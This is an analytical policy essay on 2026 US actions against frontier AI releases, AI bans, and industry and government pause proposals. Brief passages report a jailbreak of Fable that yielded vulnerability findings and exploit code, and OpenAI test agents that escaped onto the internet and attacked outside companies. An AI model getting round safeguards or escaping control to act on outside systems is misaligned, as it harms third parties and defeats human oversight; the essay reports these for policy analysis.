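The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary system could leave gaps if major developers declined to join. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order had the right structure but should have made participation mandatory. A week after her article appeared, the government used a different law to force the withdrawal of the two Anthropic models.

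### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required a licence for any foreign national to access either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the shutdown as the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

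The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. But the letter to Anthropic went much further than earlier ones, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why its legal basis was uncertain.

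The letter cited the department's power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited the power to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

To use either power, the department had to treat access to a model as an export. Someone in Toronto who sends Fable a question receives an answer, but the model's parameters never leave Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests the bill's supporters think the department lacks that authority now. The letter also applied a rule about particular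 countries to every foreigner, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

The law firm accepts that the worry about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, given what these models could reportedly do. The department therefore had a stronger case for the danger than for its authority to act.

### How strong was the evidence?

Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

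This was less alarming than it sounds, if Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is right. The company gave the same tasks to other models, and several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model tested could produce the exploit code, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but its claim is specific enough for other researchers to check, and the government has published no evidence against it.

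Officials had some reason to be cautious. They had to judge a new model quickly, and a bypass that exposes minor flaws might be an early sign of one that exposes serious flaws. Anthropic says someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. But the same is true of every company's models, so this reasoning would have justified withdrawing all of them.

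### Customers and Congress

Customers could switch to Anthropic's older models or buy from a competitor. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing partly that the department had exceeded its powers. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told developers and customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality.

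The order also took away a tool that people used to protect computer systems. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies.

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick twelve questions. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asks whether the department had followed the consultation and public-notice process that the export law requires for emerging technologies. It also asks whether officials had tested all models against the same standard, and whether they had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before ordering it to act. A published procedure would have answered most of the twelve questions in advance.

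### Why the models came back

On June 26 Lutnick allowed access to Mythos 5 to resume for certain "trusted partners", including their foreign staff. The list contained more than 100 companies and institutions, many of them large corporations, according to a Reuters report cited in The State of AI's *US Clears Anthropic to Bring Back Mythos 5*. On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable became available to the public again the next day.

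Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Government testers at CAISI evaluated both the new safeguards and those in place when the government withdrew the model and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

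The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside its evaluators, and computing power for its research. The new classifier dealt with the stated problem, but these promises probably matter more for future releases. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

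### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened the model to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argued that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. OpenAI had planned an open launch but accepted the limit as the quickest route to a broad release. The broad release came on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6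 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

The delay lasted only 13 days, and no official had sent OpenAI a binding order. But after seeing what had just happened to Anthropic, the company could hardly treat the request as optional.

### Is this licensing in practice?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system" in *The Many Open Questions*, an October 2026 article for Lawfare. He argued this at greater length in August, in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

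Conner accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the steps together did. The government set up a voluntary review, then removed two Anthropic models from the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its launch at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release. A company in this position needs permission to sell its product, even if the order calls the review voluntary.

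People with quite different politics agree, including the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, whose *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes an involuntary system of "licensing/preapproval".

In July a White House official told CNBC that the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). But in a post quoted in *Fable 6*, Lutnick had publicly said that his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

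The executive order's disclaimer doesn't settle the matter either. It covers only the order's section on frontier models, which it says creates no licensing power. Commerce acted under export law, which does allow licensing, and the June 12 letter required a licence. Conner is right about what happened to these two companies in June and July, but it is harder to say whether every frontier developer now needs permission, because the government has kept the rules secret.

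Under an ordinary licensing system, a company would at least know what to submit, how long a decision takes and how to appeal. Conner and other critics object to the lack of such a system on several grounds.

Developers can't properly prepare for the government's tests because the criteria for passing are unpublished. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the approach an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks to Politico relayed by PYMNTS. Some secrecy is sensible, since publishing a detailed hacking test could help hackers. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* proposes keeping the tests classified but publishing a simple compute or capability measure, so that developers know whether the government will review their models.

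An article in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully require approval before release unless a statute, existing or new, authorized it. Export law might authorize this, but only if courts accept that remote access is an export. Anthropic complied instead of suing. It says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in legislation.

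Conner warns that a president could show favouritism by secretly giving one political party early access to a powerful model and denying it to the other, or by holding back a company's model to help a competitor. Both examples are hypothetical. In this case, the suspicion is that officials singled out Anthropic because of its quarrel with the Pentagon. Nobody has produced proof of this, and the request to OpenAI two weeks later counts against it. Still, OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after its own, and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale although it could reportedly find the same flaws. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. If the government published its criteria for such actions, outsiders could check whether they had been met.

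A start-up with one product might not survive a 19-day withdrawal. Anthropic sent a senior executive to negotiate in Washington and could offer the government staff and computing power, which a smaller company might not be able to do. Small customers are also at a disadvantage when only 20 or 100 organisations can use a new model, because a small security firm may have to compete against large corporations that already have it. In July CNBC reported that the government was deciding who received early access to the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves.

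RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that restricting model releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their own models. Delays of two or three weeks are unlikely to have much of either effect. Uncertainty could do more harm if foreign customers conclude that the US government may switch off an American model without warning.

### The framework nobody can read

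The White House finished its voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline but wouldn't disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September, the group narrowed its request to a few central documents, including the framework and any records of the government's legal authority.

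On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which totalled 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

One of the records is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The government withheld it under three exemptions, which protect classified information, information that another law keeps secret, and privileged communications within government. The third is a surprising reason to withhold a finished framework meant for private companies. The government could have a good case for hiding the details of its hacking tests, but it is hard to see why national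 security would require withholding all seven pages.

### What the government stopped

The episode shows that a government can stop an AI release. Anthropic shut down both models on the day it received the letter. By contrast, the European Commission was still deciding whether to open formal investigations four months after its powers began. Washington could act quickly because Anthropic is an American company that ran the models on servers it controlled or rented. The threat of punishment was also credible, since a wilful breach of US export law can lead to prison.

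The order restricted access to two finished models but did not require Anthropic to stop developing new ones. Competitors kept selling their own models, including some that could reportedly do what had worried the government. With a longer ban, Anthropic would have lost customers and other companies would have had a chance to catch up, but the industry as a whole would not have slowed.

The federal executive order has a better test for which models to cover than California's SB 53. It is based on what a model can do, so an efficiently trained model isn't exempt just because it falls under a compute threshold. But the test considers only hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help a novice grow a dangerous virus might never qualify for review.

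The government acted before anyone reported serious harm from Fable and before the public could use GPT-5.6. But while officials were considering who could safely buy GPT-5.6, OpenAI was losing control of it in internal use. Some of the OpenAI test agents that got back onto the internet on July 8 were running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Axios reported the approval of GPT-5.6 that same day.

The June 12 letter restricted internal use only by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from the two models. Frontier companies employ many foreign researchers, so a longer order of this kind could slow work on a successor. The slowdown would be a side effect of nationality rules, though, and American staff could continue as before.

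It is doubtful that the withdrawal made anyone safer. It ended with two gains, a better filter and closer cooperation on testing, but Anthropic could probably have trained the filter while Fable stayed on sale. For almost three weeks, defenders went without one of their best tools, while attackers could still use other models to find the flaws described in Amazon's report.

The US government could easily enforce the order against Anthropic, but a similar order would be much less useful against a developer abroad. A letter from Washington can't force a Chinese company to withdraw Kimi K2.7. Open-weight models are even harder to control because nobody can recall them once they are published, so a letter like the one Anthropic received would have to arrive before publication. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls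 can still help if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

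## Bans on using AI, and how far economies depend on it

In June the US government kept two Anthropic models off the market for less than three weeks, and customers could use other models in the meantime. A longer or wider halt would be harder, and many people think it would be impossible because too many others now depend on AI.

### The argument from usefulness

Hospitals, banks, armies and software companies have rebuilt parts of their work around AI, and some employees forget how to do a task without it or never learn. If a ban took AI away, these organizations and their employees would notice the loss at once, while people whom the ban had saved from a future accident would never know. Users would look for ways around the ban, and pensions would shrink. Politicians who imposed such a ban would soon have to lift it, so those who foresaw this wouldn't impose one.

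Between December 2022 and April 2023, the two largest US school districts and Italy blocked ChatGPT, and all three began to relent within months.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, four months after its release. The authority saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data to train its models (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*). It also objected that OpenAI did not check users' ages.

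In mid-April the authority published its conditions for lifting the block. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to the use of their data for training, and ask users their age. ChatGPT returned on April 28. The authority had used the block to make one company change its product, not to ban AI in Italy permanently.

Kreitmeir and Raschky studied more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, comparing those in Italy with those in Austria and France before and after the block. In the first two working days after the block, Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50% less likely to release a new version of their software. The absolute drop was small, from about 24 in every 1,000 developers releasing something on an average day to about 12. The developers' total activity on the site did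 not measurably change, and releases recovered later that week.

Many Italians also got around the block. Use of the anonymity network Tor rose, and so did Google searches for VPNs, services that make a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky think the time people spent on these workarounds probably explains the drop in releases, though they didn't observe it directly.

Later research found modest effects too. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared Italian open-source developers with similar ones elsewhere and found that the Italians' productivity fell by 6.4% while ChatGPT was blocked, then returned to its earlier level. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) added Spain to the comparison. It found that experienced developers did less of their routine work without ChatGPT, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code.

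A block today would do more damage than Italy's in April 2023, because people now use AI for far more of their work. The Italian case is better evidence about enforcement than about economic damage. It shows that a single country can block a service, but determined users will still reach it.

### The school bans of 2022 and 2026

Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in its schools in December 2022, and New York City followed a month later. By May 2023 New York's schools chancellor was ready to "embrace" the chatbot's potential, and by August Los Angeles was considering looser rules (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Both districts restricted AI again in September 2026.

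New York City has begun a one-year pause on all student use of AI through eighth grade, when most students are 13 or 14. The pause covers about 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's students (Gould, 2026, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*). High-school students can use AI in limited ways, such as in lessons about AI. The wider policy, which also limits screen time, makes exceptions for assistive technology for students with disabilities, for students learning English, and for coding and robotics.

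Taitt reports in *No AI until high school* that teachers can still use approved AI tools to plan lessons and translate materials, but not to grade work, monitor behaviour or counsel a student in crisis.

The Los Angeles moratorium applies to students of every age. Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, describes it as another step in the district's effort to limit classroom technology. Dale (2026), in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, reports that software now blocks all generative AI tools on the laptops and tablets the district gives students, and that the announcement surprised the school board and parents. *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (LAist, 2026) reports mixed reactions from education experts and students.

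Compliance is easy to check on a school's own devices but very hard elsewhere. Ross (2026), in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*, points out that students can still use chatbots at home on their own devices and accounts. The bans therefore have the least effect on homework, where students are probably most tempted to let a chatbot do the work. In New York, it was still unclear days before classes began which tools the ban covered, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026).

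Still, both districts brought back restrictions after AI had become much more capable and popular, which is some evidence against the view that bans become less likely as AI becomes more useful. In New York, parents' groups had campaigned for a moratorium, and more than half of the City Council had signed a letter asking the city to halt the expansion of AI in classrooms. Schools also lose fairly little under the ban, because teachers can teach as they did in 2022 and the exceptions allow some of the most valuable uses.

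### How the Pentagon stopped using Claude

The US military is a harder test, because it was using AI in a war. Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model on the military's classified networks, and Reuters reported that the military used it in the conflict with Iran. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that in February 2026, during the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, an official conceded that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because "the other model companies are just behind" in specialised government uses.

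On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of Defense. Several civilian agencies stopped within days, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week.

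The military found it much harder to replace Claude. In March some staff were deliberately slow to do so, and others had gone back to searching large datasets with tools such as Excel, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times, *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, its system that helps the military analyse intelligence and choose targets, because it relied on Claude. Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, said certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

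The Pentagon's deadline moved from August 27 to September 29, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). Contractors had trouble even finding Claude, because it could be inside software they had bought. A Pentagon memo quoted by CBS News allowed exemptions only for critical work "where no viable alternative exists".

But by September 10, about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other companies' models, and Maven had moved months earlier, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael was defending his own policy, but even if he exaggerated, the military moved much faster than Saunders had expected.

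The Pentagon may have lost some quality in replacing Claude. Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, but the reports they link to about the difficulty of removing Claude date from March.

The Pentagon could drop Claude because it could turn to OpenAI and xAI. Michael said that relying on one model had been a mistake, and his remedy was to use several. The case shows that a very large organisation can replace an AI supplier in about half a year, but it also suggests that the military would find it far harder to give up AI altogether. Judges on the D.C. Circuit assumed as much in April, when they refused to suspend the ban on Anthropic. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), they described Claude as part of the "vital AI technology" that the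 military was buying during a war.

### What five sectors would lose

To measure how much worse off people would be without AI, researchers have to compare people who have the tool with people who don't. People who call AI indispensable often cite how many people use it or how much companies spend on it, but neither number measures that difference.

In **software**, adoption is very high. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, an Axios article, reports that Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude writes more than 80% of its internal code. But this figure doesn't measure how much slower its engineers would be without AI. METR tested AI's effect on speed in early 2025 by randomly allowing or forbidding it on 246 tasks done by 16 experienced developers. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. Those tools are now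 badly out of date. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer ones, many developers didn't want to do some tasks without AI. Their reluctance made the results unreliable, but it is decent evidence of dependence.

**Medicine** has some of the best evidence of AI's benefits. A Swedish trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to have their breast scans read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI support increased the number of cancers detected by 29% and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. However, the hospitals used a specialised image-analysis system, not a frontier model.

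In **science**, another specialised system, AlphaFold, predicts the shapes of proteins. Its developer, Google DeepMind, says more than 3 million researchers have used it. AlphaFold's published predictions would remain available even if every company stopped training new models.

The figures for **finance** mostly measure adoption. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of the UK financial firms that replied were already using AI. They rated most of those uses as having low importance to their business. Both adoption and the importance of these uses have probably risen since.

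Evidence from **defence** is mainly testimony. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official blamed the gap on features missing from those systems, such as AI agents and access to email, so this one person's estimate doesn't measure what the military lost by dropping Claude.

### The money at stake

According to Axios, roughly 40% of the US stock market is "tied to the AI narrative", and a record one-third of US wealth depends on those shares. Axios doesn't explain how these figures were calculated, so they are best treated as rough estimates. Microsoft's shares, for example, may rise and fall with hopes for AI, but the company would still sell office software if those hopes collapsed.

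In February 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together forecast about $500 billion of capital spending for the year, much of it on data centres for AI. This spending raises measured economic growth. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only 4% of the economy. He cautioned that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, so other industries would have grown more.

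A new data centre adds to economic output during construction, even if nobody ever uses its chips, so Furman's number doesn't mean that AI made American workers more productive. The spending shows how much investors expect from AI and how many people would lose money if they were wrong.

### Does usefulness make AI unstoppable?

Dependence on AI is a strong reason not to switch off existing models, but a much weaker reason to think that nobody can stop the training of stronger ones, since hospitals and programmers would keep the tools they have. The VPNs that Italians used to get around the block also wouldn't give anyone access to models that were never trained.

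Existing models need replacing even if nobody wants more capable ones, because their knowledge goes out of date and attackers discover ways around their safeguards. According to Anthropic's evidence in the California case, Claude can't be updated like ordinary software, so the company has to train a new model to replace the old one. A halt that lasted several years would therefore need to allow some training at roughly the current level of ability. Inspectors would have the difficult job of telling this maintenance apart from an attempt to build something stronger.

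Investors also help fund the AI services people already use, partly because they expect AI to keep improving. If training stopped, some of the companies they fund might fail. Another firm could then buy the models and keep the services going by charging enough to cover the cost of running them. Character.AI's platform, for example, attracted a winning bid within two months of the company's bankruptcy filing in October 2026. But prices could rise, and some free services would probably end.

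Investors' losses could be large but bearable. If Axios is right that AI-linked shares make up 40% of the market's value, and a halt cut their price by 30%, the market would fall by about 12%, before any knock-on effects. By comparison, US shares fell by about 25% between January and October 2022. A sudden halt might do more harm than this, because lenders have financed data centres and construction firms depend on new orders. Those are good reasons to slow down gradually and give companies notice.

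Governments have also stopped things that people needed far more than chatbots. In spring 2020 they closed schools, shops and borders within weeks. People accepted this because they could see the danger and expected the closures to be temporary. A pause in AI training would disrupt daily life much less, but the danger from AI is harder to see.

### The cost of waiting

A better objection to a halt is that it would delay future benefits. People who are ill now might die before a stronger model helped researchers find a cure. Their deaths would matter just as much even though they don't yet depend on that model.

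Whether pausing AI development would save lives on average depends on how much it reduces the risk of catastrophe and how many deaths stronger AI would prevent. Suppose stronger AI would prevent 1 million deaths a year, and a pause postponed it by two years. The delay would lead to 2 million deaths, while a catastrophe that killed everyone would cause about 8 billion. The pause would therefore save lives on average if it reduced the probability of that catastrophe by more than 2 million divided by 8 billion, or 0.025 percentage points. If AI would instead prevent 30 million deaths a year, about half the worldwide total, the pause would have to reduce the probability by more than 0.75 percentage points.

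This calculation counts only people alive today, and nobody knows the true probabilities. It also assumes that a pause would make AI safer. If researchers learned little during the two years, or a less careful developer used the time to catch up, patients would have died with little or no gain in safety. But anyone who thinks there is a serious chance of catastrophe, and that two more years of safety work would greatly reduce it, should accept a substantial delay in medical progress.

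Governments could also keep some of AI's benefits during a halt by exempting specialised systems for health and science. Some medical AI, such as the Swedish breast-screening system, doesn't need a frontier model. The exemption wouldn't preserve every benefit, since a more capable general model might enable discoveries that specialised systems can't.

### Who gains, who bears the risk and what voters think

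The benefits and risks of faster development go to different people. AI companies' founders, employees and shareholders gain most directly. The richest tenth of American households own close to 90% of household-owned shares, according to Federal Reserve data. Many other people have some retirement savings in the stock market, and users everywhere gain from better tools. But an engineered pandemic or a loss of control could kill people who own no shares and have never used a chatbot, including those in countries with no say over American companies.

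In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of US adults said development was too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said it was too slow. According to Our World in Data, a Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

These polls weaken the argument that the public would never tolerate a slowdown. People can use today's AI every day and still want companies to take longer over the next version. However, people who think AI is moving too fast don't necessarily support a halt, and some of that 64% might change their minds if a slowdown reduced their retirement savings.

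## Calls and promises to slow down, 2023 to 2026

Many people who build AI also say they want its development to slow down. Since 2023, researchers and executives have signed public calls for a slowdown, and the leading companies have promised in their own policies to stop development under certain conditions. The companies later weakened several of those promises, mostly because they feared competitors would continue.

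### The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, wanted the laboratories to spend the time writing shared safety rules. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

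No major laboratory paused. Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and said OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. The company may therefore have met part of the request without changing its plans. Musk founded an AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July, and Google released Gemini in December. No government imposed a moratorium, though the letter probably made officials take the subject more seriously.

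Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, said the letter asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite pause because he thought the safety problem might take decades to solve. The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru objected that the letter drew attention away from harms AI was already causing.

Dario Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. He argues that the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so researchers would have had little to study. He is probably right about research on the models themselves. But the companies could have used six months to agree on common tests and limits, which they still lacked in 2026.

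In October 2025 the institute published a much shorter statement about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. It called for a ban on developing such systems until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that companies could build them safely. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists, as well as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign. Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement set no end date, and it would have left ordinary AI research alone. However, there is no agreed test for when a system is about to become superintelligent.

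### How Anthropic and OpenAI weakened their promises

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels of danger and set out the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. It reserved the right to loosen these limits only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

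Other companies soon made similar promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves.

Anthropic widened its exception in October 2024. Under the new version, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to the total risk. It promised to admit the danger publicly in that case and press the US government to regulate. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic also narrowed its security standard, which no longer required it to stop sophisticated thieves among its own staff.

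The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development even if others continued. Under its new policy, it would delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic argued in the policy that one developer pausing while careless ones continued "could result in a world that is less safe". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

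Under its December 2023 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated each model's risk after safeguards. It would release only models rated "medium" or lower and stop developing any model rated above "high". The April 2025 version kept a rule to "halt further development" of a model with critical capabilities until the company had worked out the necessary safeguards.

But the April 2025 version also let OpenAI lower its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a system would raise the risk for everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. To lower its requirements, OpenAI would have to confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and remain more careful than the competitor. OpenAI also stopped tracking mass persuasion under the framework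 and left it to its usage rules.

Both companies argued, reasonably, that a careful developer that stops may lose its influence over the industry and do little to reduce the danger. But these changes made the promises weakest when competition gives a company a reason to continue, which is when a promise to stop is most valuable. Each company also decides for itself whether a competitor has been reckless enough to justify lower standards.

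### Warnings from inside the companies

On June 4, 2026, less than four months after dropping its promise to stop alone, Anthropic warned in a paper that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. According to Axios, the paper made Anthropic the first frontier company to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a pause in development across all countries. The paper is consistent with the February policy, since a joint pause would not let a careless competitor take the lead.

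Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta then signed the *Pacing the Frontier* petition, which urged the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. Some signatories went further than their employers. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming growth in AI's abilities to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction".

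The warnings became sharper in early September, just as OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it promoted as a generational leap. A few days later, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (making an AI system behave as its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

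### Amodei's essay of September 12

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026. He said he had changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to accelerate its own development around the summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies in July. He proposed three steps, which need not happen in strict order.

The first was for every frontier company to admit outside evaluators and treat them much like employees. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would examine both the finished models and how the company trains them, check whether it keeps its promises, and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step immediately.

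In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. In the third, those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states, above all China.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that three competitors responded within nine hours. Musk, whose xAI had become part of SpaceX, quoted the essay and wrote "Dario is right", but he did not commit his company to anything. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and later promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but cautioned that "the details need working through".

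A company could accept evaluators and still train its next model as fast as before, because evaluators observe and report but can't order the company to stop. Only the second step would directly limit the speed of development, and Berkowitz doubted whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed from the start, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

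### The rejection in Washington

The Trump administration had rejected a pause before Amodei's essay appeared. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said earlier that week that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't. He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI.

David Sacks, an investor who had advised Trump on AI, made a different objection. On September 12 he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

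Trump also pushed back, and Parekh recalls that Washington dismissed the slowdown as a hoax. According to Basu, the president saw American leadership in AI as part of his legacy and vowed not to "stifle" the technology. But he was under pressure to respond to the escaped agents. In a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of Americans thought slowing AI development would be good, and 73% worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

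### The White House accord, commitment by commitment

Trump's answer was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed with six companies on September 29. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes its four layers of controls:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how well they are aligned, during training as well as after release. It watches for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and ensures that its models don't break into other systems.
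2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
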